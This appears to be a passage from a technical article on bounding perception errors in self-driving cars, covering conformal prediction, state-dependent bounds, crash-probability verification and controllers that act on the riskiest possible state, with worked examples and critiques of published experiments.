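In practice, misses cluster because a shadow or patch of fog affects many consecutive readings. In the extreme case, the 50 readings are either all covered or all missed, and the probability that all are covered is 91.2%. If misses instead come in independent one-second blocks, five seconds contain five blocks, and the probability is $0.912^5$, or 63%. With the same blocks, the probability over a minute is 0.4%.

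Correlation thus makes drives without a miss more common. But it also concentrates the misses in the remaining drives, and consecutive errors push the car farther off centre than scattered ones.

Engineers can avoid estimating the correlation by using the union bound. A one-minute drive has 600 readings, so for 95% coverage of the whole drive, the probability of missing any given reading must be at most 0.05/600. That is 99.992% coverage per reading, which usually requires a very wide bound. Conformal prediction can avoid such a wide bound by treating a whole drive as a single case.

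### Conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose a team has 199 one-minute drives that it didn't use to fit the bound, with the true position recorded throughout. The team wants a bound that holds for an entire new drive with 95% probability.

1. For each drive, find the largest difference between the reading and the true cross-track error at any moment. This is the drive's score.
2. Sort the 199 scores from smallest to largest.
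3. Multiply 200, the number of drives plus one, by 0.95. The result is 190, so take the 190th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.42 m.
4. On the road, treat every position within 0.42 m of the reading as possible.

If nothing distinguishes the new drive from the 199 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a sorted list of all the scores. It exceeds the 190th smallest of the old scores only if it lands in one of the last ten places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. The argument doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve or readings within a drive to be independent. It also holds when the perception module is poor, although the bound is then wide.

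For $n$ drives and a permitted miss rate of $\beta$, the rule is to take the score in place

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, no finite bound has the required coverage. A target of 95% therefore takes at least 19 drives, and 99.9% takes at least 999. Applying the rule separately to each of 600 readings, at 99.992% each, would take 11,999 drives.

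For an ellipsoid network, the score can be the largest value of $r$ during the drive instead of a distance in metres. If the 190th smallest score is 1.3, the team enlarges every ellipsoid by 30%, which keeps the shapes that the network learned and gives them a known coverage. The team could correct the Bayesian network's cloud in the same way, by stretching it around its midpoint.

### What the new drives must have in common with the old

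Statisticians call the assumption behind the sorted list exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 200 scores is equally likely. For a robot steered by a camera, Suganda and Hu (2026) explain in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* that the calibration runs and the new run must come from the same distribution, with the same controller, sensors, perception software, class of environment and spread of starting states. The length of the drive matters too, because a large error has many more chances to occur in an hour than in a minute.

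The perception network doesn't need to have been trained on the conditions, as long as the calibration drives include them in the right proportion. Adding deliberately chosen failures would change that proportion, so this is again ruled out.

Runtime correction makes it hard to keep the controller the same between calibration and deployment. A car that acts on the bound visits different positions from one that acts on its uncorrected readings, so calibration drives with the uncorrected controller may not represent drives with the corrected one. The team can repeat the calibration with the correction switched on, but if this changes the bound, the car's behaviour changes again. One solution is to freeze the bound and use a further set of drives only to measure its coverage.

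Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over drives. As with the 91.2% average, the bound can still fail every time in a particular fog bank or on a particular bend, as long as few drives include it. Someone who makes two typical drives a day should expect the bound to fail during one drive about every ten days.

The 95% is also an average over possible sets of calibration drives. A team that happens to collect 199 easy drives gets a bound that is too narrow. In nine out of ten calibration sets of this size, the true coverage is between about 92% and 97%.

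Suganda and Hu make the guarantee more specific by calibrating separately for different situations, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each of their robots follows a leader and must keep it within the camera's field of view. Its estimates have larger and more variable errors near the edge of the view, so Suganda and Hu group situations by distance from the safety limits. For each group, they take the largest error from each calibration run while the robot is in that group, and use these errors to calculate a separate bound. A lane-keeping team could do the same for the middle and edges of the lane, or for clear air and fog. Each group needs at least 19 drives for 95% coverage, and the system must be able to identify the current group. Suganda and Hu's robots do this from the estimated state, because the true state is unavailable.

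### Bounds that vary by region

A single bound for the whole drive has to be wide enough for the places with the largest errors, so it is unnecessarily wide everywhere else. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the true states into regions with separate bounds and still gives one guarantee for the whole run. Each calibration run's score for a region is its largest error there. With $M$ regions and a permitted miss rate of 5%, each region's bound may fail in at most $5\%/M$ of runs, so by the union bound, at most 5% of runs have a failure in any region.

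Dividing the state space into more regions lets the bounds fit the errors more closely, but leaves each region a smaller share of the 5% failure allowance. With seven regions, each bound may fail in only 0.7% of runs. If 1,500 calibration runs all pass through a region, its bound is the tenth-largest score in that region, whereas a single bound for the whole state space would be the 75th-largest score.

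Waite and colleagues use a search algorithm to set the region boundaries. The search favours narrow bounds in regions that the vehicle visits often or early in a run, because early uncertainty grows as the run continues. They use separate runs to choose the regions and to calibrate the bounds, because otherwise the regions would fit the calibration runs better than new runs.

The test case is Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. A network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the true speed. Training included images with different levels of contrast, but the 4,000 recorded runs used blurred images, which made the network's errors vary greatly with position. Half of the runs were used to set the bounds and half to test them.

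The researchers then calculated every position the car could reach over 90 steps if each error stayed within its bound. A narrower set of reachable positions makes it easier to prove the car is safe. With seven regions, the widest set measured 0.115 on a track 1.8 units long. An earlier conformal method, whose bound varies with time since the start, gave 0.225, and a single bound gave 0.939. The position of the boundaries mattered as well as their number. With equal-sized regions, going from four to five more than doubled the widest set, from 0.230 to 0.520.

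Later in the year, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) let the permitted miss rate differ between regions. The paper also added a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car's errors were largest near the corner. The table compares the solution with the smallest total reachable set for each method.

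| | Mountain Car, by region | Mountain Car, by time | Racing car, by region | Racing car, by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Widest set | 0.115 | 0.177 | – | – |
| Smallest verified distance to wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time | 256 h | 48 h | 213 h | 196 h |

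For Mountain Car, the time-based method did better than in the first study because Geng and colleagues tried several ways of dividing its calibration data. Using regions still reduced the widest set by 35%, but the calculation took five times as long because the software has to follow both possibilities separately when a set of reachable positions overlaps two regions.

For the racing car, the two methods gave bounds of almost the same total size, probably because every run started in nearly the same place with the same throttle. The car therefore reached the corner at about the same time in each run, and a bound based on time could follow the errors nearly as well as one based on regions. Cars on public roads reach bends at very different times, which should favour regions. The regional bounds covered 97.5% of test runs, above the 95% target, and Geng and colleagues think the union bound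 made them wider than necessary. Allowing different miss rates helped slightly for the racing car but made almost no difference in the best Mountain Car result.

Both studies use bounds that depend on the true state, so a car on the road has to invert them. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m when the car is within 0.5 m of the lane centre and at most 0.4 m when it is farther out. A reading of 0.4 m to the right could come from a true position between 0.3 and 0.5 m, under the smaller error limit, or between 0.5 and 0.8 m, under the larger one. The inverse bound is therefore 0.3 to 0.8 m. If the errors stay within their regional bounds for a whole drive, the inverse bound contains the true position throughout, so the 95% probability also applies to the inverse bound.

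### From detection rates to a crash probability

Coverage is the probability that the bound holds, and an error outside the bound doesn't necessarily cause a crash. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a crash directly, for a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. Their perception module outputs only whether it detects the obstacle, so they model its detection rate at each distance.

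They divide the distances into bins and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. They again use the union bound to set the confidence of each interval. For example, with 42 bins, an overall confidence of 95% requires 99.88% for each interval.

These intervals describe the average rate in a bin, but a detector may work better at the near end of the bin than at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data by logistic regression and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes within the bin. Narrower bins need less widening but contain less data.

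The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process, in which the probability of moving from one state to another is known only to lie within a range. The program PRISM combines this model with one of the car and its brakes, and calculates the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a crash.

The researchers ran the main test in CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and YOLO11 as the detector. They drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s and collected 181,000 data points. They then ran the braking system 500 times, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, and the car crashed 330 times. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 70% for the true crash probability.

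The full method's range contained this interval for every bin width tested. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for narrow bins. An older method, which treated the measured detection rates as exact, never produced a range that contained it. With a simulated detector whose true rates were known, the ranges became quite wide for large bins, so they could be correct without being very informative.

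The proof assumes that the widening is large enough, which depends on how well the fitted curve matches the detector. The model also assumes that each detection depends only on the current state, not on earlier detections. Real misses cluster, and the 181,000 data points come from only 500 approaches to the same car. The intervals may therefore be narrower than the data justify, even though they held in this test. The method is useful for deciding whether a braking system is safe enough to deploy, but it doesn't estimate where the obstacle could be while the car is driving.

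### Reweighting for a different mix of conditions

If conditions change after calibration, the simplest response is to collect new calibration drives. If only the mix of conditions has changed, engineers can reweight the old drives instead. Each old drive's weight is the share of current drives that take place in its conditions, divided by the share of calibration drives that did.

Suppose 10% of drives were in fog at calibration, but 50% of drives on a winter route are. Each foggy drive then gets a weight of 5 and each clear one a weight of 0.56. The new drive also gets a weight, and the team places its unknown score at the top of the list. The team then chooses the smallest bound for which the scores above it make up at most 5% of the total weight, instead of counting places in the list.

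With 199 calibration drives, 20 of them in fog, and the largest errors all in fog, the bound is the second-largest score. Without the weights, it would be the tenth-largest. Weighting also makes the bound more sensitive to individual drives. By a common measure of effective sample size, the 199 weighted drives are equivalent to only about 72 unweighted ones.

Reweighting requires knowing the share of drives in each condition, which weather records or logs from ordinary cars can supply. Nobody has to measure the true position again. But reweighting assumes that fog affects the readings exactly as it did during calibration, and it can't help with a condition that is missing from the calibration drives.

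A team that doesn't know the new mix can allow for the worst case. If the probability of any group of drives changes by at most $\epsilon$, the coverage falls by at most $\epsilon$. The team needs a credible value for $\epsilon$ but no feedback from the road. This may be enough for a small change, but in the winter example $\epsilon$ is at least 0.4, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to at most 55%.

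### Adapting the bound to recent misses

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about what has changed. After each case, it compares the bound with the truth and adjusts the permitted miss rate for the next one:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \gamma(\beta - m_t)$$

Here $\beta$ is the target, $\beta_t$ is the rate used to calculate the current bound, and $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast $\beta_t$ adjusts. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\beta_t$ by 0.0095 and widens the next bound. Each success raises $\beta_t$ by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel one miss. If $\beta_t$ falls to zero or below, the bound has to include every possible state.

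The long-run miss rate approaches the target however the weather changes, because a sustained excess of misses would keep lowering $\beta_t$ until no further miss was possible. With $\beta_1 = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the average miss rate over $T$ cases differs from the target by at most $0.96/(\gamma T)$, which is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases and about 1 point after 10,000. At ten readings a second, 10,000 cases take nearly 17 minutes. The guarantee applies to the average over that time, so misses can still cluster in a fog bank if there are enough successes before or after it.

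The method also needs the true state soon after each reading. This is easy to get when the task is to predict where another vehicle will be in one second, because the car can wait and measure. In lane keeping, the car can't measure the true state reliably, even if it waits. A test car with a precise satellite receiver and a surveyed map could supply it, but most customers' cars have no such equipment. A manufacturer could equip a few cars in a fleet and use their misses to update the bound for all of them. The bound would then adapt to the roads and weather that those few cars encountered, and a customer's car in different conditions would get no correction from its own misses.

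## Feeding the controller the riskiest possible state

An inverse bound gives a set of states the car could be in, but a controller such as the Stanley rule accepts only one state at a time. Miao and colleagues choose the most dangerous state in the set and give it to the unchanged controller as if it were the car's actual state. The driver with the bad speedometer does the same by assuming that the needle always reads 5 mph too low.

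### From a set of states to one reading

At each time step, the correction has five stages:

1. Take the module's reading, $y$.
2. Compute the set $M^{-1}(y)$ of states that could have produced it.
3. Discard the states that lie outside the invariant set $R$.
4. From the rest, choose the state $\hat{x}$ with the highest value of a risk function $J$, a score that ranks states by how near they are to being unsafe.
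5. Work out the reading that a perfect module $h^*$ would give at $\hat{x}$, and pass it to the controller.

In symbols, the choice of state and the corrected loop are:

$$\hat{x} = \underset{x \,\in\, M^{-1}(y)\, \cap\, R}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ J(x)$$

$$x(t+1) = f(x(t),\ g(h^*(\hat{x})))$$

The last stage is trivial in this system. All three numbers in the reading are also components of the state, so $h^*$ just copies them.

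Braking shows the effect. A car travelling at speed $v$ with a gap $s$ to a stopped car needs a constant deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2s}$$

to stop just in time. At 20 m/s, a reading of 40 m calls for 5.0 m/s². Suppose the set of possible distances runs from 30 to 44 m. The riskiest state is then 30 m, which calls for 6.7 m/s².

If the true distance is 30 m and the module keeps placing the stopped car 10 m too far away, the uncorrected car brakes at 5.0 m/s² all the way and hits it at 10 m/s, while the corrected car stops in time. If the module is right and the distance is 40 m, the corrected car brakes harder than it needs to and stops 10 m short, provided the set keeps the same width as the car approaches.

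### The theorem and its assumptions

Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car never leaves $R$. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The car starts in $R$.
- The module conforms to the bound, so the true state is always in $M^{-1}(y)$.
- With perfect readings, the controller keeps the car in $R$ from every state in $R$.
- If $J(x_1) \geq J(x_2)$ and a command keeps a car at $x_1$ in $R$, then the same command keeps a car at $x_2$ in $R$.

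The proof is by induction on time steps. If the true state is in $R$ at one step, it is also in the set of possible states by conformance, so the third stage leaves at least one candidate, the true state itself. The chosen state $\hat{x}$ is therefore at least as risky as the true state. Since $\hat{x}$ is in $R$, the controller's command would keep a car at $\hat{x}$ in $R$. By the last assumption, the command also works for the true state, which is no riskier, so the real car is still in $R$ at the next step.

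The proof uses conformance only to show that $\hat{x}$ is at least as risky as the true state. It therefore still holds when the bound excludes the true state, as long as every state within the bound is riskier. If every candidate distance is between 30 and 44 m and the true distance is 50 m, the car only brakes harder than it needs to.

Feeding the controller the riskiest state also halves the sampling error of the Bayesian network's $N$ estimates, because a miss is harmful only if the true state is riskier than all of them. The probability of a harmful miss is therefore $1/(N+1)$ instead of $2/(N+1)$.

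A car that always braked to a stop would also satisfy most safety requirements. Miao and colleagues rule this out with a softer condition, that the corrected system should interfere as little as possible, but they give no exact measure of interference.

### Why the ordering suits braking

The last assumption has the least obvious justification. It holds for braking behind a stopped car if the speed is known. If two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one 30 m from the obstacle and the other 44 m, and both brake equally hard, the second always stays 14 m farther from the obstacle than the first, so any command that keeps the first car from hitting it also keeps the second from hitting it.

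Such systems, which engineers call order-preserving, are much easier to control under uncertainty than systems in general. Hafner and Del Vecchio (2011) describe safety control with imperfect state information as prohibitive for general nonlinear systems, and study order-preserving ones instead. Del Vecchio (2008) had used the same property for collision avoidance between vehicles. Her algorithms track only the upper and lower limits of each set of possible states, so computation grows in proportion to the number of variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses the property to verify safety from a few selected simulator queries instead of a dense sample of states.

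The ordering is less reliable for claims about a whole drive than for claims about a single command. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a car that brakes when a detector finds an obstacle is always at least as safe when it is farther away or moving more slowly. Miao and colleagues cite this idea as similar to their own.

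The 2021 study includes a simple case in which starting closer to an obstacle is safer. A car travels at 11 m/s, can brake at 10 m/s², and gets one chance per second to detect the obstacle. The detection probability rises steadily from zero at 20 m to one at the obstacle. A car that starts 13 m away has a 31.5% chance of avoiding a crash, but one that starts 14 m away has only a 29.6% chance, because it is less likely to detect the obstacle in time to brake. In another case, a faster car is safer because it reaches the distance at which the controller brakes harder sooner than a slower car does.

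To see how common such exceptions are, the researchers built a small model of the braking system and compared 17 pairs of states. Because the model groups nearby states together, it leaves some transitions unspecified, and there were 11,664 ways to specify them. For 15 pairs, the supposedly safer state was at least as safe as the other in all 11,664 cases. For the other two pairs, this was true in only 50% and 66% of cases. The researchers think these two pairs lie near a boundary where the controller changes how hard it brakes.

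These exceptions are consistent with the theorem's assumption, which compares the effect of one command on two states. But they show that the intuition "farther away is safer" needs checking when detection or braking changes abruptly with distance. The ordering also fails if there is a car behind, because braking as if the obstacle were 30 m away could cause a rear-end collision that braking for 44 m would have avoided.

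### Why it can fail for steering

Steering a car away from one edge of its lane moves it towards the other. Suppose the example car, with its 4 m lane and Stanley rule, could be anywhere from 0.6 m left of the centre to 1.1 m right of it. The right-hand end of this set is closer to an edge, so it is riskier. The controller therefore receives "1.1 m right" and turns the wheels 10° to the left. If the car is really 0.6 m left of the centre, this moves it 5 cm closer to the left edge in a single step.

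One such step is harmless. But if an error persists and keeps the true position at the left end of a set 1.7 m wide, the car is 0.86 m left of the centre after six steps, or 0.6 seconds. The set then runs from 0.86 m left to 0.84 m right, so the left end is now riskier and the controller steers right. At the next step the right end is riskier again. The wheels keep switching between about 8° left and 8° right, and the car stays near 0.85 m left of the centre.

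A controller that used the midpoint of each set would end up at the same 0.85 m, but it would take several seconds to get there and wouldn't swing the wheels back and forth. In this example, acting on the riskiest state makes the steering rougher without keeping the car any closer to the centre.

The car can leave the safe region $R$ when the set of candidate positions is nearly as wide as $R$. Suppose $R$ is the band within 1.25 m of the lane's centre, where a car 1.5 m wide just stays between the lines, and the set includes one position 1.24 m to the right of centre and another 1.24 m to the left. The command that suits the right-hand position would move a car at the left-hand position 5 cm outwards, to 1.29 m, which is outside $R$. The command that suits the left-hand position would likewise move a car at the right-hand position out of $R$.

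For a lane-keeping controller with this $R$, the fourth assumption is false for every possible risk function $J$. Because $J$ gives each state a number, one of the two candidates must have a risk at least as high as the other's. The assumption then requires that candidate's command to be safe for both, but neither candidate's command is.

Miao and colleagues illustrate the assumption with lane keeping. They compare a car at the edge of the lane with one in the centre, both pointing straight ahead, and apply full throttle without steering to both. If the first car stays in $R$, so does the second. But driving straight affects both sides of the lane equally, so the example doesn't show the conflict.

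Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues had the same difficulty with a water tank that must neither empty nor overflow. They rank water levels only against others in the same half of the tank, where moving towards the middle is supposed to be safer. A similar ranking for a car would compare positions on the right only with other positions on the right, so a set that includes both sides would have no single riskiest state.

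Control theorists have long used controllers that act on a worst-case estimate of the state. A known complication is that the worst case may not be unique. *Structural properties of minimax policies for a class of differential games* introduces a more general principle for problems in which several sequences of states are equally bad.

The method can still work for steering when the whole set is on one side of the centre. If the car is between 0.3 and 1.1 m to the right, steering as if it were at 1.1 m brings it 5 cm closer to the centre from anywhere in that range. The proof compares only the chosen state with the true one, so the ordering has to hold within each set that occurs on the road, but not across the whole lane. Narrow bounds make this more likely, as well as improving comfort.

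### One score for several dangers

A car following another vehicle can leave its lane, turn across it or hit the vehicle ahead, and $J$ has to rank all three dangers on one scale. Miao and colleagues divide a weight by the distance to the unsafe boundary in each quantity and take the largest result. With absolute values added so that both edges of the lane count, the function is

$$J(x) = \max\left\{\frac{0.2}{\frac{\pi}{2} - |\psi|},\ \frac{0.4}{\frac{W}{2} - |d|},\ \frac{0.4}{s}\right\}$$

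Here $\psi$ is the heading error in radians, $d$ the cross-track error, $W$ the lane width, and $s$ the distance left before a collision. The printed formula measures $d$ only from the boundary at $+W/2$, so if $d$ were negative on the left, a car on the left-hand line would count as safer than one in the centre.

An earlier version by Miao and colleagues lists the weights clearly, and both vehicles' speeds have a weight of zero. They chose the weights by trial and error to satisfy the theorem's ordering assumption.

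If distances are in metres, the equal weights of 0.4 mean that, at ordinary following distances, the riskiest candidate is normally the one nearest the edge of the lane, whatever its gap. In a 4 m lane, the cross-track term is 0.2 even when the car is centred, and the gap term exceeds that only when less than 2 m remains before a collision.

Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s behind a stopped vehicle, points straight ahead, and has two candidate states:

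| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre | 0.2 m | 0.5 m |
| Gap | 30 m | 44 m |
| Cross-track term | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Gap term | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Braking needed | 6.7 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |

The rule chooses B, so the controller brakes at 4.5 m/s². That is less than the 5.0 m/s² it would have used for the uncorrected reading of 40 m, and too little if A is true. Reweighting would help here, but not when the candidates require different kinds of action, such as hard braking for one and steering for the other, because no single command would suit both.

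An alternative is to choose the worst value of each quantity separately. The controller would then receive a gap of 30 m and an offset of 0.5 m, which is one corner of the box around the candidates. This restores the safe choice for braking but does not resolve the conflict between the two sides of the lane.

The zero weights for speed also matter, because a gap of 30 m gets the same score whether the vehicle ahead is stationary or moving away. They would make no difference if every candidate had the same speeds. The car can measure its own speed, but the reading doesn't include the speed of the vehicle ahead.

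### When no possible state lies in the invariant set

If the third stage discards every candidate, no state is left to choose, and Miao and colleagues give no rule for this case. This can't happen under the theorem's assumptions, because the true state is always in both the bound and $R$. An empty result therefore means that either the bound doesn't contain the true state or the car is outside $R$.

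Suppose the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s². At 20 m/s it needs 25 m to stop, so $R$ contains only gaps of 25 m or more. If the estimates run from 15 to 23 m, all of them are outside $R$, and full braking is the sensible response. It might not prevent a collision, but with a true gap of 20 m it would cut the impact speed from 20 to about 9 m/s. If the estimates are too low, the car stops unnecessarily. Steering has no equally obvious command when the discarded candidates are on both sides of the lane.

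Even before the set is empty, a riskier estimate can make the car brake less. With estimates of 26, 33 and 40 m, the rule chooses 26 m and the car brakes at 7.7 m/s². If the lowest estimate is 24 m instead, it falls outside $R$ and the rule discards it. The riskiest remaining candidate is then 33 m, so braking drops to 6.1 m/s².

This happens because the cloud consists of separate points. If the software treated it as a continuous range from 24 to 40 m, the riskiest state in $R$ would be 25 m, and the car would brake at the full 8 m/s². As a simple safeguard, the software could apply maximum braking whenever it discards a candidate.

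A more general answer is to hand control to a fallback, but the car has to be somewhere the fallback can work. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a drone that lands when its perception becomes unreliable. Landing is dangerous over trees or roads, so the controller slightly adjusts the normal flight beforehand to keep a safe landing area within reach. Similarly, a lane-keeping car whose fallback is to stop would already need enough distance from the vehicle ahead when its set of candidates became empty.

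### The CARLA experiment

Miao and colleagues tested the correction in CARLA on a combination of lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. The car had the dynamics of a Tesla Model 3 and drove at a set speed behind another vehicle. A run was unsafe if the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead.

The perception module used the object detector YOLOv8n to find the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to find the lane lines. A depth camera supplied the distances needed to convert their outputs from image positions into a reading. The researchers fine-tuned both networks on images from the CARLA simulator, so the failures that followed weren't simply due to a lack of training on its images.

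The three tracks were a left curve, a right curve and a straight road. Weathers 1 to 5 had decreasing amounts of fog and rain, and weather 6 was clear. The researchers deliberately picked extreme conditions for the first five.

The three steering controllers were based on entries to a racing competition. Pure Pursuit steers towards a point some distance ahead on the path, Stanley uses a modified form of the rule from the running example, and the third uses a simplified geometric calculation. All three shared the same speed control, which braked hard when a formula for safe following distances required it.

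Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers make 54 scenarios. With perfect readings from the simulator, all 54 were safe. This supports the theorem's assumption about the controller but doesn't prove it, since the assumption covers every state in $R$ and the researchers only approximated $R$. With the raw perception module, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe. Adding the correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 (73%) safe.

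The table shows how many of the three tracks each controller completed safely with the correction. Without it, every entry would be zero.

| Weather | Pure Pursuit | Stanley | Simplified geometric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (worst) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
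| 5 (mildest) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 33 of 45 |

The choice of controller made a large difference. In nine combinations of weather and track, the simplified controller succeeded and Pure Pursuit failed, and the reverse never happened. Weather had a less consistent effect, and the correction recovered more scenarios in weather 2 than in the milder weathers 3 and 4. It recovered 8 of 15 scenarios on the left curve, 12 on the right curve and 13 on the straight road.

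The researchers chose weather in which the raw module failed, and the table gives one result for each scenario, so the 73% isn't an estimate of how often the method would work on the road. The figure also doesn't distinguish between collisions and lane departures. Separate figures would have been useful because the method has a much stronger justification for braking than for steering.

### Why twelve scenarios still failed

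Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 failures and found that in each one the bound did not contain the true state. The theorem assumes that this never happens, so they conclude that imperfect conformance caused the failures.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. One plotted run lasts at least 280 time stamps. At the bound's overall miss rate of 8.8%, a run of that length would have about 25 misses if they were spread evenly. Many of the 33 recovered scenarios probably had misses too, and the researchers don't compare the two groups.

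All three controllers used the same perception module and bound, yet one recovered every scenario and another recovered fewer than half. Pure Pursuit may have taken the car to positions that were rare in the log, where the bound was less accurate. It may also tolerate a wrong state less well, or the riskiest candidate may have been a poor choice for steering in some runs. Recording the true state, all the candidates and the chosen one would distinguish these explanations.

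The experiment also lacks a comparison with a milder correction, such as giving the controller the average of the Bayesian network's estimates. The network learned from the module's past errors, so even the average should remove some of the bias. This comparison would have shown how many of the 33 recoveries came from the network and how many from choosing the riskiest state.

### What the correction costs

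To measure interference, Miao and colleagues compared each corrected car's finishing time with its time under perfect perception. Times increased by 2.8% on average, and by 1.0% to 5.2% in individual scenarios.

The performance loss was nearly the same in clear weather: the published figures average 2.6% for the nine clear-weather scenarios and 2.9% for the 33 recovered ones. The researchers write in their introduction that no correction is needed when none of the possible states threatens $R$, but their formula replaces the reading at every step. The set of possible states it uses has to be wide enough to cover perception errors in fog.

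Completion time is a poor measure of steering, since a car can swerve without losing much time. Miao and colleagues show the steering commands for one clear-weather run on the left curve. The commands mostly match those under perfect perception, but where the curve tightens slightly, the set widens and the correction produces a large steering command, as the earlier steering example would suggest. Passengers would notice it, though it adds almost nothing to the completion time.

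The experiment is older than the paper's 2026 date suggests. In *Publications*, his list of his own work, Miao dates a working paper with the same title to 2023. His related master's thesis, *Safe autonomy*, followed in April 2024. YOLOv8n dates from 2023 and LaneNet from 2018, so the raw module's 45 failures are weak evidence of how often a current detector would fail in the same fog. The correction doesn't depend on a particular detector, but engineers who replaced either network would have to collect new records and fit the bound again.

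## Other ways to act on the bound

The riskiest-state method picks a state and then a command for it, so it can miss a command that is safe for every state in the set. In the earlier example of a car that could be 1.24 m to either side of the lane centre, the command for each position was unsafe at the other. But if the car is parallel to a straight lane, driving straight ahead is safe from any of its possible positions, because the safe band extends 1.25 m to either side of the centre.

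Several groups have built controllers that search for such commands directly. Others act later, on the planned path or on the finished command.

### Controllers that are safe for the whole set

Reversing the order of the two choices gives a different requirement. The controller looks for one command $u$ that works for all the candidates:

$$f(x, u) \in R \quad \text{for every } x \in M^{-1}(y) \cap R$$

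The 2019 work by Dean and colleagues, which treated the camera and its network as a "virtual sensor", designs the controller around a limit on the sensor's error. The limit is valid only near the training data, so the controller has to keep the car there. But how well it does so depends on the size of the error. A one-dimensional version shows when this circular argument works. Suppose the error is at most $e_0$ at the training states and grows by at most $S$ for each metre away from them. Suppose also that disturbances such as wind push the car up to $\rho_0$ away from the training states, and that each metre of perception error adds at most $G$ metres. The largest error then satisfies

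$$e_{max} \leq e_0 + S\,(\rho_0 + G\,e_{max}), \quad \text{so} \quad e_{max} \leq \frac{e_0 + S\rho_0}{1 - SG}$$

provided that $SG$ is less than 1. For the example car with a correct heading reading, $G$ is 1, because a constant bias moves the car by exactly the size of the bias. Let the training states lie along the lane centre, with $e_0 = 0.05$ m and $\rho_0 = 0.1$ m. If $S$ is 0.5, the error never exceeds 0.2 m and the car stays within 0.3 m of the centre. If $S$ is 0.9, the limits are 1.4 m and 1.5 m, which are of little use in a 4 m lane. If $S$ is 1 or more, there is no limit at all.

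The method needs a known, linear model of the car's motion. It also needs dense samples around each training state to estimate $S$. At a spacing of a tenth of the radius, that takes about 100 samples per training state if the state has two quantities and 10,000 if it has four. The main proof assumes that the true state alone determines the image, so handling changing weather would need an extension.

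A year later, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, dropped the requirement that the dynamics be linear. A control barrier function $B(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The ordinary rule for a car with perfect readings is

$$\dot B(x, u) \geq -\alpha B(x)$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under the command $u$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The car may approach the boundary, but it has to approach more slowly the closer it gets, and at the boundary it may go no farther.

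With imperfect readings, the controller has only an estimate $\hat x$, which differs from the true state by at most $\epsilon$. The measurement-robust rule subtracts a margin:

$$\dot B(\hat x, u) - \epsilon\,(L_1 + L_2 |u|) \geq -\alpha B(\hat x)$$

The constant $L_1$ limits how fast the parts of the rule that don't involve the command can change with the state, and $L_2$ does the same for the command's effect. Together they ensure that if the rule holds with the margin at the estimated state, the ordinary rule holds at the true state. The margin grows with the size of the command, because a strong command may have a different effect at the true state than at the estimated one.

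We can illustrate the margin with a simplified version of the example car, in which the command sets the sideways speed directly. If $B = 1.25^2 - d^2$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second, then $L_1 = 2.5$ and $L_2 = 2$.

| Estimated position | Rule with no error | Rule with an error of up to 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m right of centre | Outward speed at most 1.31 m/s | Outward speed at most 0.35 m/s |
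| 1.2 m right of centre | Outward speed at most 0.05 m/s | Inward speed at least 0.35 m/s |

The margin causes a different problem near the centre, where the car may be on either side. If the estimate is 0.2 m to the right and the error can be 0.3 m, no steering command is sure to bring the car closer to the centre. The rule can then hold only if moving straight ahead satisfies it with the margin included. In this example, that is possible for all estimates that leave the side uncertain only while $\epsilon$ is below 0.52 m.

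That limit comes from the formula rather than the road, since a simplified car that drives straight ahead stays in the band from any position inside it. Checking every possible state directly would find the command to drive straight, but Dean and colleagues note that such a check is difficult in general. Their formula replaces it with a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every time step. The solution is the command closest to the original controller's that still obeys the rule.

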